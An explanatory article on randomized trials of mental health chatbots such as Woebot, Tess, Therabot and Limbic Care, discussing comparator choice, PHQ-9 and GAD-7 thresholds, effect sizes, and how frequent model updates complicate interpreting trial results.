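# Randomized trials of mental health chatbots and the problem of constantly updated models

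## Therapy chatbots, randomized trials and model updates

A mental health chatbot is a computer program that exchanges messages with people in distress to help them feel or cope better. Many borrow from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a talking treatment in which people learn to notice unhelpful thoughts, test them against the facts and change what they do. Researchers have tested such programs in randomized trials since 2017. The early programs chose their replies from scripts written by people. Newer ones run on large language models, which compose text as they go, and the companies that make those models replace them often. Because a trial takes years, the chatbot it tested may no longer exist by the time the result appears, and doctors, regulators and users have to work out how far the result applies to its successor.

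### How a chatbot produces a reply

Suppose a student types: "I failed my exam, I can't sleep and I feel useless."

A scripted chatbot looks up its reply. Its software searches the student's message for listed words and patterns, finds "can't sleep" and "useless", and applies a rule that ranks them, perhaps putting self-criticism before sleep. The rule leads to a branch of a decision tree containing a reply that a clinician wrote months earlier, such as "Useless is a label. Shall we look at the evidence for it?", with yes and no buttons below it. The student's choice selects the next branch. Woebot and Tess, two early CBT chatbots, worked in roughly this way, according to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Woebot's software matched patterns in the user's typing to the most relevant reply that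 therapists had approved, and Tess delivered its scripts by text message.

Every sentence the student could receive is already in a file, so a clinician can read them all before launch. But the program is rigid. If the student had written "bombed the final, been staring at the ceiling since three", the program might have found no matching pattern and fallen back on a stock line of sympathy. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a review that pools trials, lists this among the known weaknesses of scripted programs, along with stiff phrasing and frequent repetition.

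A generative chatbot has no such file and instead uses a large language model, which a company has trained on vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* describes how the model learns statistical relationships in training, such as which words occur together and how sentences usually run. The model stores these relationships in billions of adjustable numbers. When the student's message arrives, the software adds it to the end of a text that already holds the company's instructions and the conversation so far. The model calculates a probability for every word fragment that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The reply might connect the exam to the sleeplessness and the word "useless" in a paragraph that no person wrote or checked. Because the draw usually involves chance, the same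 message sent twice can produce different replies.

Many products combine scripted exercises with some generated conversation. Wysa, which began as a scripted chatbot, now runs generative AI within fixed rules, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*. Woebot's app closed in 2025.

### The layers of a generative product

The large language model a chatbot is built on is called its base model, and it is seldom made specifically for mental health. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, a 2026 review of 20 studies, found that developers had started with general-purpose models such as GPT, LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen and added the mental health components. A product therefore has several layers, and different people can change each of them.

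| Layer | What it does with the student's message | Who can change it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Calculates the words of the reply | The supplier, often a different company from the seller of the chatbot; the seller can also switch suppliers | Users may sense a new tone; researchers can be sure only if the seller records and discloses the exact version |
| Fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples, such as counseling dialogues) | Makes some kinds of reply likelier, for instance a question before any advice | The seller, or the supplier on the seller's behalf | Nobody outside, except through altered replies |
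| System prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation) | Sets role, tone and limits, such as "do not diagnose" | The seller, within minutes | Nobody outside, except through altered replies |
| Reference material | Provides text, such as a sleep exercise, that the software looks up and adds to the model's input | The seller's clinical or editorial staff | Users who had seen the old exercise |
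| Safety filters | Check the message and the draft reply for signs of danger, and may substitute a crisis number | Seller and supplier, each for its own filters | Mainly the few users whose messages set a filter off |
| Interface | Displays the reply, sends reminders, and controls how much earlier conversation reaches the model | The seller | Users, at once, for anything on the screen |

A system version is one exact combination of all six layers. From here on, a model update means any change to the system version that can alter the replies users get, whether a new base model or a new sentence in the system prompt. In *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, an editorial in *JMIR Mental Health*, Torous and four co-authors (2026) criticize papers that reduce the layers to the phrase "we tested ChatGPT". Other researchers cannot repeat or interpret such a test. The editorial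 adds that the layers can determine whether a system misses a safety warning.

Changes to safety filters are hard to evaluate in a trial. If only three of two hundred participants write something that triggers the crisis filter, the seller could rebuild that filter completely and the average symptom score would hardly move, even though the change might matter more to those three people than any other.

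Scripted chatbots change too, but anyone with the old and new scripts can compare them and find every altered line. A generative chatbot has no equivalent script, so a researcher who suspects an update has to send the same messages many times to both versions and compare the distributions of replies, which requires the old version to still be running.

### Random assignment, comparators and blinding

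People tend to try a chatbot when they feel bad, and many people who feel bad improve within a couple of months whatever they do. Comparing scores from before and after use cannot separate this improvement from any effect of the chatbot. Comparing users with non-users does not solve the problem, because people who download a therapy app probably differ from those who don't in age, motivation and how ill they are.

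In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the chatbot, so the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Any later gap between them must come from what they received or from luck, and statistics can put a bound on how much is due to luck. Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Standardized effect sizes are far from “Standardized”* that the comparison has to be between the two groups at the same point in time. How far the chatbot group has improved since its first day is a separate question.

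The comparator is what the other people in a trial receive instead of the tested chatbot. A trial measures the difference between the two groups, so the meaning of its result depends on the comparator. Under a waiting-list control, the comparison group gets nothing during the trial and access to the chatbot afterwards. If the chatbot group does better, the cause may be the CBT content, but it may also be the daily attention, the feeling of finally doing something, or the discouragement of people told to wait. An active control, such as a workbook, another app or sessions with a human therapist, also takes up time and attention. The more closely it resembles the chatbot in everything except the ingredient being tested, the more of these other explanations it rules out. Torous asks for comparators that match the chatbot in structure, attention, credibility and the expectation of benefit, and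 few things other than another plausible digital program can do so.

Expectations are hard to equalize without blinding, which means keeping people unaware of which group they are in. Drug researchers blind participants with a dummy pill that looks like the real one, but people know whether they are using an app or are on a waiting list. Researchers can try to blind users by giving both groups chatbots with the same interface, but scripted and generated replies may feel different within a few messages.

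A partial remedy in trials of ordinary psychotherapy is to have an interviewer who does not know the assignments rate each patient's symptoms. The trial databases that Harrer and colleagues used count this as one of four criteria for low risk of bias. This remedy does not help when participants rate their own symptoms on a questionnaire, because they know their assignments.

### PHQ-9, GAD-7 and the smallest change that matters

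Two such questionnaires recur throughout the chatbot literature. The PHQ-9 asks how often, over the last two weeks, nine problems have bothered the person, from little interest in doing things to thoughts of being better off dead. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27, with higher totals indicating worse depression. Mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The manual, *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*, gives the example of a 43-year-old woman with three answers scored 1, two scored 2 and three scored 3. Her total of 16 is in the moderately severe range.

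The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety with seven questions, a range of 0 to 21, and thresholds at 5, 10 and 15. In *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006) chose the seven from thirteen candidates and checked them against telephone interviews with 965 patients. A score of 10 or more identified 89% of the patients whom the interviewers diagnosed with generalized anxiety disorder, and 82% of the other patients scored below 10.

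The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 are quick, free and easy to put in an app, but scores depend partly on how people interpret the questions. epocrates' *A single emphasized word changed PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores* (2026) summarizes a randomized experiment in which interviewers gave 200 American adults both questionnaires twice in one telephone call. For half the participants, the interviewers stressed the word "bothered" the second time and explained that symptoms should count only if bothersome. Scores on both scales fell about 2.6 points more in that half than in the other, with no treatment in between. The experiment didn't test questionnaires that people fill in on a screen, but a shift of that size from a change in how the questions were asked is a reason to worry that participants who know they got the chatbot and want it to have worked may report fewer symptoms.

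The usual threshold for a change that matters to a patient is 5 points on the PHQ-9. It comes from Löwe, Unutzer and colleagues (2004), who doubled the questionnaire's measurement error in *Monitoring depression treatment outcomes with the patient health questionnaire-9* and did not ask patients what change they could feel. The usual threshold for the GAD-7 is 4 points, from *Sensitivity to change and minimal clinically important difference* (2020), which used data from 261 people in a trial for chronic depression.

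Researchers who asked patients found lower thresholds. Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, used data from 1,122 people in two depression trials to estimate how far a symptom score must fall for a patient to have an even chance of reporting "feeling better". The average was 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7, but it was much higher for people who were more ill at the start, up to 14 points on the PHQ-9. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, studied 400 British primary care patients and estimated a threshold nearer 2 points on either scale, or about a fifth of the starting score for people with moderate symptoms.

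The PHQ-9 cannot reliably detect changes that small in one person, though patients may well notice them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, pooled data from 42,548 people and found that an individual's score has to change by 5.72 points before one can be 95% confident that the change exceeds measurement error.

All these thresholds concern change in one person, whereas a trial reports a difference between group averages. An average advantage of 1 point could mean that everyone in the chatbot group gained 1 point, too little for anyone to notice, or that one person in five gained 5 points, a benefit well worth having, and the rest gained nothing.

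### Effect size

Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert the difference between groups into a common unit by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

effect size = (comparator group's average − chatbot group's average) ÷ standard deviation

With the subtraction in this order, a positive number favors the chatbot because lower scores are better. The standard deviation usually combines the spread in both groups. Small trials slightly overstate the result. Multiplying it by a correction factor of approximately 1 − 3/(4*v* − 1), where *v* is the number of participants minus two, gives Hedges' *g*.

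In an invented trial, the comparator group ends with an average PHQ-9 score of 12 and the chatbot group with 11. The standard deviation is 5, which is realistic, since Wang and colleagues found 5.24 in their pooled sample. The effect size is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. The small-sample correction lowers it to 0.19 with twenty participants and makes no visible difference with several hundred. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen chatbot user would have a lower score than a randomly chosen member of the comparator group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

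For comparison, antidepressants have an effect size of around 0.3 on a different depression questionnaire, and specialists still disagree about whether that is large enough to matter. After a review used the figure to argue against prescribing the drugs to adults with major depression, Hieronymus, Jauhar and colleagues (2020) addressed the dispute in *One (effect) size does not fit at all*.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effect size depend on how much the participants differ from each other. If the invented trial enrolled people who were more alike, so that the standard deviation was 2.5, the same 1-point benefit would give an effect size of 0.4. Researchers also disagree about whether to use the standard deviation at the start, at the end, or of the changes in between. Harrer and colleagues recalculated the pooled effect of psychotherapy for depression in several such ways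 from the same set of trials and got results from 0.65 to 1.24.

### Three years of trial, nine months of model

Researchers need roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.2 at the conventional level of statistical significance, and recruiting that many people is slow. The hypothetical timeline below assumes that the supplier replaces the base model every nine months.

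| Months | The trial | Base model in the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Researchers choose the chatbot, write the plan and get ethical approval | A |
| 9–21 | They recruit participants, who start using the chatbot as they join | B, then C from month 18 |
| 21–27 | The last participants finish and fill in their final questionnaires | C |
| 27–36 | Researchers analyze the data and a journal reviews the paper | D |
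| 36 onward | Doctors and users read the result | E |

The researchers examined model A when they chose the product, but the trial's participants used model B, model C or both, and readers can get only model E. The published average therefore combines results from at least two treatments, in proportions that depend on when people joined.

Published studies lag behind current models. Among the 20 studies in the 2026 counseling review, the most recent GPT model was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When Torous and the other editors copyedited their editorial in June 2026, they used GPT-5.5. They also warn prospective contributors that research on models no longer in use is "generally of historical rather than practical interest". A three-year trial would struggle to meet that standard. The seller could avoid blending results from different models by keeping model B running until the last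 participant finished, but the result published in month 36 would then describe a model that had since been replaced three times.

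## Trials against a waiting list

Therabot was the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began building it at Dartmouth in 2019, according to Valley News (2026). They compared it with a waiting list. Trials of a scripted chatbot for new mothers and a well-being app for students also used waiting lists, and a fourth trial, in Mexico, compared an app with no app. None of the four comparison groups got a substitute, so the trials test only whether people do better with the product than without it.

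### How the Therabot trial worked

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers sorted participants into these three groups, then randomly assigned people within each group to Therabot (106 in total) or a waiting list (104). Many participants met more than one criterion. Robert Meadows, reviewing the paper in The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, lists 142 with depression, 116 with anxiety and 89 at risk of an eating disorder.

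One of the three groups in the Dartmouth trial had an elevated risk of an eating disorder but no established disorder, according to *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review from October 2026, so for that group the trial is evidence about prevention. Dartmouth's announcement of the results, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), incorrectly described participants as diagnosed with one of three conditions, including an eating disorder.

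For four weeks, the app prompted the chatbot group daily to talk to Therabot. The group could still use it for the next four weeks, but the prompts stopped. Under the registered plan in Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, the comparison group had no app and filled in questionnaires every four weeks.

Therabot ran on two base models from 2023, Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, according to the review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. The models have 7 billion and 70 billion adjustable numbers, respectively. The developers fine-tuned them on mental health dialogues curated by experts, using a technique that compresses the original numbers, leaves them fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. The whole system took more than 100,000 hours of human work. Jacobson told Dartmouth that in evaluations of earlier versions, more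 than two years before the results came out, over 90% of replies had followed good therapeutic practice. That reassured the team enough to go ahead, although participants used a later version.

Staff checked Therabot's replies only after participants had received them. They contacted participants 13 times to correct inappropriate replies and intervened another 15 times over safety concerns. If Therabot detected signs of suicidal thinking, it also displayed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line. Jacobson personally monitored all the messages, with the participants' consent, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. At the average rate of use, that meant more than 25,000 messages from participants, plus Therabot's answers. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by a research team. The same software sold without that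 supervision would be a different treatment, and its first 106 customers would be far too few to reveal a rare harm.

Heinz and colleagues report that about 95% of the chatbot group used Therabot. Participants sent an average of 260 messages, were active on 24 days and spent 6.18 hours on it, or about 15 minutes per active day. Individual totals ranged from 1 to 1,557 messages. The most active participant used Therabot on 60 days, so these counts must include the later weeks without prompts as well as the first four.

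Participants also rated their therapeutic alliance with the chatbot, meaning the trust and sense of shared work that patients usually have with a therapist. The average was 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 5, which the researchers consider comparable to what outpatients report about human therapists. This comparison was not randomized. People on the waiting list had nobody to rate, so the researchers compared Therabot's users with patients from other studies, whose circumstances were different.

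### From a 51% fall to a 3.7-point difference

Dartmouth announced that participants with depression had experienced an average 51% reduction in symptoms, and it repeated that figure in July 2026 in *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). The 51% is the Therabot group's improvement from its own starting point. The waiting-list group also improved, according to the PHQ-9 scores in The Mental Elf.

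| Time since the start | Average fall with Therabot | Average fall on the waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.13 points | 2.63 points | 3.50 points |
| 8 weeks | 7.93 points | 4.22 points | 3.71 points |

If 7.93 points is a 51% fall, the Therabot group must have started at about 15.5, just inside the moderately severe range. Someone who started at the same score and improved by the waiting-list average would have ended about 27% better without a chatbot. The waiting-list group therefore improved by more than half as much as the Therabot group. The difference between the groups was 3.71 points, or about 24% of the starting score.

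Some of the improvement in the waiting-list group was to be expected, because the researchers chose people whose scores were high on the day they enrolled, and some of those scores would have fallen by the next questionnaire regardless of treatment.

A difference of 3.71 points is still substantial. The trial had only about 70 depressed people in each group, which by a rough calculation gives a 95% uncertainty range from a little under 2 points to a little under 6, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Missing data is also unlikely to have distorted the result much, because only seven of the 210 participants dropped out.

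The average Therabot user improved by more than 5 points, the usual threshold for a change that matters. If the changes followed a bell curve with the spread that the trial found, about 70% of Therabot users and a little under half of the waiting list had improved by at least 5 points at week 8. On that estimate, Therabot produced a worthwhile improvement in roughly one extra person in four. This is less striking than 51%, but it would be a very good result for a phone app.

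Dartmouth's other two headline numbers, a 31% fall in anxiety and a 19% fall in concerns about weight and body image, are also changes within the Therabot group. The differences between groups again favored Therabot. For anxiety, the effect size was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight, with a 95% range at eight weeks from 0.32 to 1.26. For weight concerns, it was 0.82 at four weeks and 0.63 at eight, with a 95% range at eight weeks from 0.07 to 1.18, so the benefit could have been trivial or large. Neither questionnaire has an agreed threshold for a change that patients would care about.

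Jacobson went further when the results came out, calling them comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". The trial had no group treated by a therapist, so he must have been comparing improvement under Therabot with improvement in other studies, but how much patients would have recovered anyway varies from group to group.

The result also may not apply to people who differ from the participants. About 60% had at least a bachelor's degree, and all had volunteered to try an AI chatbot. Around 27% were already in other treatment, including 17 people who had both medication and psychotherapy. Randomization should have spread these people fairly evenly between the groups, but Therabot may affect someone with no other help differently from someone who already sees a therapist.

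### Woebot after childbirth

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list does not guarantee a favorable result. In *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety*, Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the scripted chatbot Woebot among 267 people who had given birth within the previous three months. They randomly assigned 144 to use the app for eight weeks and 123 to wait eight weeks before getting it. Users generally found the program feasible, acceptable and satisfying, which were the trial's main endpoints.

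The researchers examined depression, a secondary endpoint, only in the 97 participants who had raised symptoms at the start. They used the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. Scores fell by an average of 0.7 points with Woebot and did not change on the waiting list, an effect size of 0.16. With only 97 people, this result is compatible with no benefit and with a benefit of 2 points. Scores on a separate questionnaire for depression around childbirth did not clearly differ between the groups. Stress fell more with Woebot, by 1.59 points on the Perceived Stress Scale (95% range 0.73 to 2.4), but this was one of several exploratory outcomes, so the difference could be due to chance.

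The trial was planned for 450 participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.30. The sponsor ended enrollment after 296 people had consented, because the trial had already met its target for including underrepresented groups and the sponsor wanted results sooner. Recruitment closed in January 2024, and the paper came out in October 2026, after Woebot's app had shut down.

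*Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety*, a May 2025 news summary from 2 Minute Medicine, describes much better results for Woebot after childbirth. The six-week trial it covers enrolled 184 women with symptoms of depression or anxiety. Scores on the childbirth questionnaire reportedly fell by more than five points with Woebot and by one on the waiting list, and over 70% of Woebot users improved meaningfully on at least one scale, compared with 30% of the controls. The summary names no authors or journal, so readers can't check these numbers against a paper. The numbers are also hard to reconcile with the results from Ajayi and colleagues, who found that scores barely changed in a larger group. Until someone identifies the trial, the 267-person study is the better guide.

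Improvement on a waiting list varies between trials. Therabot's depressed controls improved by 4.22 points in eight weeks, while Woebot's did not improve. Differences in recruitment may explain this. Heinz and colleagues advertised to the public and took people with clinical-level symptoms, whereas Ajayi and colleagues recruited mothers already enrolled in a research platform and excluded anyone who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Readers therefore cannot subtract the improvement on one trial's waiting list from another trial's headline figure.

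### Flourish and students who were not ill

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, draws on several large language models. Sunnie asks users how they feel, talks it over with them and suggests an activity, such as writing down three good things or paying someone a compliment. In the fall of 2024, the researchers randomized 486 undergraduates at two American universities and a community college. They gave half the students access to Flourish for six weeks and told them to open it at least twice a week. The other half had no access but kept whatever support their college already offered. Cachia and colleagues call this control condition a waiting list, but "usual support" would be an equally accurate name.

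By the sixth week, students with access to Flourish reported more positive feelings than the comparison group, with an effect size of 0.33. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but faster in the app group, which also gained more in belonging and resilience. Mindfulness and a broad measure of psychological well-being stayed steady in the app group but declined in the comparison group. If the study had followed only app users, Flourish would probably have seemed to have no effect on those last two measures. Even an untreated comparison group helps separate an app's effect from that of exams and deadlines, which can lower everyone's scores.

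The chatbot had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The students had enrolled for reasons other than illness, so they had little room to improve. They also received little treatment, typically using the chatbot for only 5 to 20 minutes a week.

The gains in well-being are statistically fragile. The researchers report eleven tests of whether the groups diverged over time. Eight had *p*-values below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but the smallest was 0.013. The strictest common correction for eleven tests would lower the threshold to about 0.0045, which none of them meets. That correction is harsh when outcomes overlap as much as these do, and eight small effects in the same direction are more persuasive than one. Still, the first two authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares, so an independent replication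 would be more valuable than usual.

Cachia and colleagues concede that the benefits may come from general engagement, or from students reporting what they thought the researchers wanted. In reply, they cite written comments in which 58% of respondents described better well-being when asked what using the app was like. These comments don't help much, since students who simply enjoyed the attention could have written the same thing.

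### An app for women in Mexico

In the largest of these trials, three economists studied 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe psychological distress (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026, *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*). The treatment group had free access to a mental health app for three months and the control group had no access, according to Power's *Well-Being Mobile App for Mental Health*. Over six months, access improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations. The women with the app also slept better and missed less work, and the economists found no evidence of harm.

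The trial's registration, *Digital Mental Health* (2025), lists the GAD-7, the PHQ-8 and a five-question well-being index as the main endpoints, so this result, unlike Flourish's, concerns symptoms as well as well-being. The participants were also less like the educated volunteers in the Therabot trial. Veeva's *Evaluating the Impacts of a Well-Being Mobile App in Mexico* gives the eligibility requirements as a low income, a smartphone and no graduate schooling. The registry entry also lists a planned enrollment of 4,000, about twice the number in the paper, and records that participants knew which group they were in.

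The women received an app that combined a chatbot built on large language models with an emotional diary and structured courses, according to BiotechHunter's *Evaluating the Impacts of a Well-Being Mobile App in Mexico*. The 0.3 applies to the whole app, and the diary and courses alone might have done as well.

Women who got the app were more likely to seek ordinary psychotherapy, which counts against the fear that chatbots draw people away from it. The extra therapy did not account for most of the improvement. Use of the app was high in the first month and then dropped, but the benefit persisted. Angelucci and her co-authors point out that participants went on doing what the app had taught them. If that is why the benefit lasted, the women had learned most of what helped them within weeks, and a change of base model in month four would have mattered little to them.

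### What waiting does to the people who wait

In a trial like Therabot's, one of two people with the same PHQ-9 score might get an app that delivers therapeutic exercises and checks in every day, while the other waits two months for access.

The Mental Elf credits Heinz and colleagues with planning equal contact with both groups where possible, but only the group with the chatbot could be sent daily invitations to use it, so that group received more attention. Its members also expected to improve, which may have lifted their mood or only changed their answers. The telephone experiment that epocrates summarized shifted PHQ-9 answers by nearly as much as Therabot's 3.71 points.

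A participant on the waiting list may be disappointed, because he asked for help and a computer put him in the group that doesn't get it yet. He may also put off seeking other help. Without the trial he might have called a therapist this month or downloaded a rival app, but now he may decide to wait for the free chatbot.

Attention and hope are real benefits to the person who has the chatbot, even if a cheaper program could supply them, so someone deciding whether to download Therabot has no reason to subtract them from its measured benefit. But the trial itself creates the disappointment and postponement, since a depressed person who has never heard of Therabot is not waiting for it. If waiting made the controls worse than they would otherwise have been, the trial overstates Therabot's benefit even compared with ordinary life without it.

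Therabot's 3.71 points may have come partly from daily prompts and the feeling that someone was paying attention, and partly from how its replies handled a particular person's thoughts. None of the four trials had a third group with a plausible but inert app, and a comparison with a waiting list alone cannot show how much each source contributed. This matters when the base model changes. A new model might well preserve a benefit that came mostly from the prompts and attention, but it could increase or eliminate one that came from the replies.

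### Why researchers still use waiting lists

The best argument for a waiting list is that, for many people, the realistic alternative is no treatment. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were in no other treatment when they joined. Jacobson estimates that the United States has only one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety, and Meadows cites the head of a British mental health trust who told the BBC that waits for psychological therapy there exceed a year. A health service that has an app but no spare therapists needs to know whether offering the app does more good than offering nothing, and can investigate why later.

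The Mexican trial provides the best evidence on that practical question. It was large, lasted six months and enrolled women on low incomes, and the economists concluded that the app's benefits were considerably larger than its cost. A health ministry could act on that without knowing whether the chatbot, the diary or the courses produced the benefits, provided the app it bought still resembled the one in the trial.

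Researchers also defend waiting lists on ethical grounds. Ajayi and colleagues chose one so that every participant would eventually get Woebot and nobody vulnerable would miss out on something that might help. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison group still went eight weeks with nothing from the trial, when they could have had a workbook or a simple app from the first day and Woebot afterwards. Also, because both groups had Woebot from week 8, the follow-ups at weeks 12 and 16 could no longer compare people who had the chatbot with people who didn't.

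The practical argument also doesn't cover every use of a chatbot. Heinz described to Valley News a patient who leaves a therapy session with an assignment, such as facing something she fears, and uses a chatbot to guide her through it. She already has a therapist and an exercise, so to learn what the chatbot adds, researchers would have to compare patients like her with patients who get the same therapy and do the same exercise on their own.

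## Trials against self-help material, other activities and human therapy

Researchers can rule out some of the explanations that a waiting list leaves open by giving the comparison group something to read, do or attend. An e-book gives a depressed student information but no accountability, whereas a therapy group provides both company and treatment. So far, chatbots have outperformed an e-book, performed about as well as a workbook and a children's book club, and reduced anxiety more than group therapy. These results depend at least as much on the choice of comparison as on the chatbots.

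### Woebot, Tess and an e-book about depression

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (2017) reports what Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile believed was the first randomized trial of a text-based therapy chatbot. They recruited 70 students aged 18 to 28 through a university community's social media page. For two weeks, 34 of them could chat with the chatbot, Woebot. The other 36 got a link to *Depression in College Students*, a free e-book from the US National Institute of Mental Health. At the time, Woebot was a decision tree inside a messaging app. Every day or two it opened a conversation, asked how the student was feeling and taught a piece of CBT through a short video or a word game.

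At the end of the trial, PHQ-9 scores averaged 11.1 with Woebot and 13.7 with the e-book, an effect size of 0.44. Anxiety scores did not clearly differ. About 9% of the Woebot group and 31% of the e-book group had dropped out, and the researchers estimated the missing scores from the data they had. These estimates are sound only if the dropouts did not differ from the other students in ways the researchers hadn't measured. If some students left the e-book group because they felt better and saw no need for another questionnaire, the estimate of Woebot's advantage is too high.

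The e-book describes the signs of depression, the available treatments and where to get help, but it teaches no CBT. Woebot therefore differed from the e-book in both content and format, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which difference mattered. When they asked students for the best thing about Woebot, twelve mentioned what they had learned, seven its empathy or personality, and nine the accountability of regular check-ins, which a simple reminder app could also provide.

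A year later, *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues, 2018) reported a trial that used the same e-book, with 75 students from 15 American universities. One group had Tess for two weeks with daily messages, and another for four weeks with less frequent messages. The rest got the e-book and were promised Tess afterwards. Only one student dropped out. Compared with the e-book group, both Tess groups improved on anxiety, but only the two-week group improved on depression. The reported effect size for depression was 0.68, larger than Woebot's.

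That figure deserves less weight than Woebot's 0.44. The groups were uneven from the start, with an average GAD-7 score of 9.5 in the e-book group and 6.7 in the two-week Tess group. The two-week group also completed its final questionnaire after two weeks, and the e-book group after four. Students in the middle of a term can feel quite different two weeks later, so the comparison mixes the effect of Tess with the effect of the extra time. The e-book readers also knew they would get Tess later, so they were partly on a waiting list. Their symptoms got slightly worse during the trial, which accounts for some of the gap.

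The Tess trial was also an early example of researchers restricting changes to a chatbot during a study, which they did to keep all the content as mental health professionals had approved it. The team could not report language errors until the study was over. Eleven of the 50 Tess users complained that it misunderstood them or could not handle unexpected answers. A company running an ordinary product would have started fixing those faults in the first week.

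Both papers have authors from the company that made the chatbot, and both trials were small and short. Historically, they mattered mainly because they persuaded other researchers that a chatbot could hold students' attention for a few weeks and might reduce symptoms. They could not show that conversation delivers CBT better than a page of text, because neither comparison group received any written CBT.

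### The same exercises in a chatbot and in a PDF

The developers of Limbic Care, an app whose chatbot runs on large language models, came closer to testing the effect of the conversation itself. They recruited 540 American adults who had raised scores for depression or anxiety and were not in therapy. They assigned 322 to the app and 218 to a PDF workbook with the same lessons and CBT exercises. Participants chose a course on sleep, worry or low mood but did not have to use it. They were paid for answering weekly questionnaires, but not for using the app or the workbook.

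Because the written content matched, a difference between the groups would have suggested an effect of something the app added, such as the conversation, the tailoring of exercises to the user or the convenience of having it all on a phone. After six weeks, the two groups felt almost the same, even though one had used its material much more than the other.

| Average over six weeks | Limbic Care | PDF workbook |
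|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Total time in use | 61 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Fall in PHQ-9 score | 2.97 points | 2.81 points |
| Fall in GAD-7 score | 2.70 points | 3.46 points |

Anxiety fell more in the workbook group, but this probably means little. That group started about one point higher, so its scores had more room to drop, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for starting scores. For depression, a rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% range for the difference between the groups, from about 1 point in the app's favor to about 0.6 points in the workbook's. The trial was therefore large enough to show that the app is unlikely to have a substantial advantage on depression, at least over six weeks.

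The developers had predicted that the app would be at least as good as the workbook. A non-inferiority trial tests this kind of prediction. Researchers decide beforehand how much worse a treatment can be and still count as good enough, then check whether the whole uncertainty range stays within that margin. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence, because a small enough trial will fail to find a difference between almost any two treatments. By the rough calculation above, Limbic Care would pass with a margin of 1 point on the PHQ-9, but this would only show that it was about as good as a workbook that people hardly read.

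People in the workbook group looked at their PDF for an average of 16 minutes over six weeks, and for half a minute in the last week. Their depression scores fell by nearly 3 points. Some of them may have done exercises away from the screen, which the website could not record, but most of this improvement probably had other causes. Many people would probably have improved anyway, and answering weekly questions about their mood may itself be a mild form of support. The same applied to the app group, and their extra 45 minutes with a chatbot produced no further improvement that the questionnaires could detect.

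Limbic's researchers draw a more hopeful conclusion from one feature, the guided session, in which the chatbot asks a user about a particular problem and separate machine-learning models then choose suitable exercises. About 30% of the app group completed at least one session, and anxiety fell faster in people who completed more. But users chose whether to do these sessions, and those with the energy for an 11-minute interview about their worries may already have been recovering.

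The researchers also compared the 94 people who had completed a guided session with 90 workbook users who had read at least six pages. Depression and anxiety improved about equally in both groups. Of the four outcomes, only scores on a questionnaire about coping with work, home and social life favored the guided sessions (*p* = 0.033). The simplest way to test whether the guided sessions help would be to randomize app users to versions with and without them.

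The engagement result still has some value. Therapists often set homework that patients don't do, and a clinic might reasonably prefer the version that people still open in week six. But the purpose of opening an app is to get better, and in this trial people opened the app more than twice as often as the workbook without getting any better on average.

Limbic Care also caused no visible harm. In each group, a little over a third of participants reported some new physical or mental health problem during the six weeks, and the researchers linked no serious event to the app. They excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, so the trial provides little information about the users for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous.

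### Rosie and the children's book club

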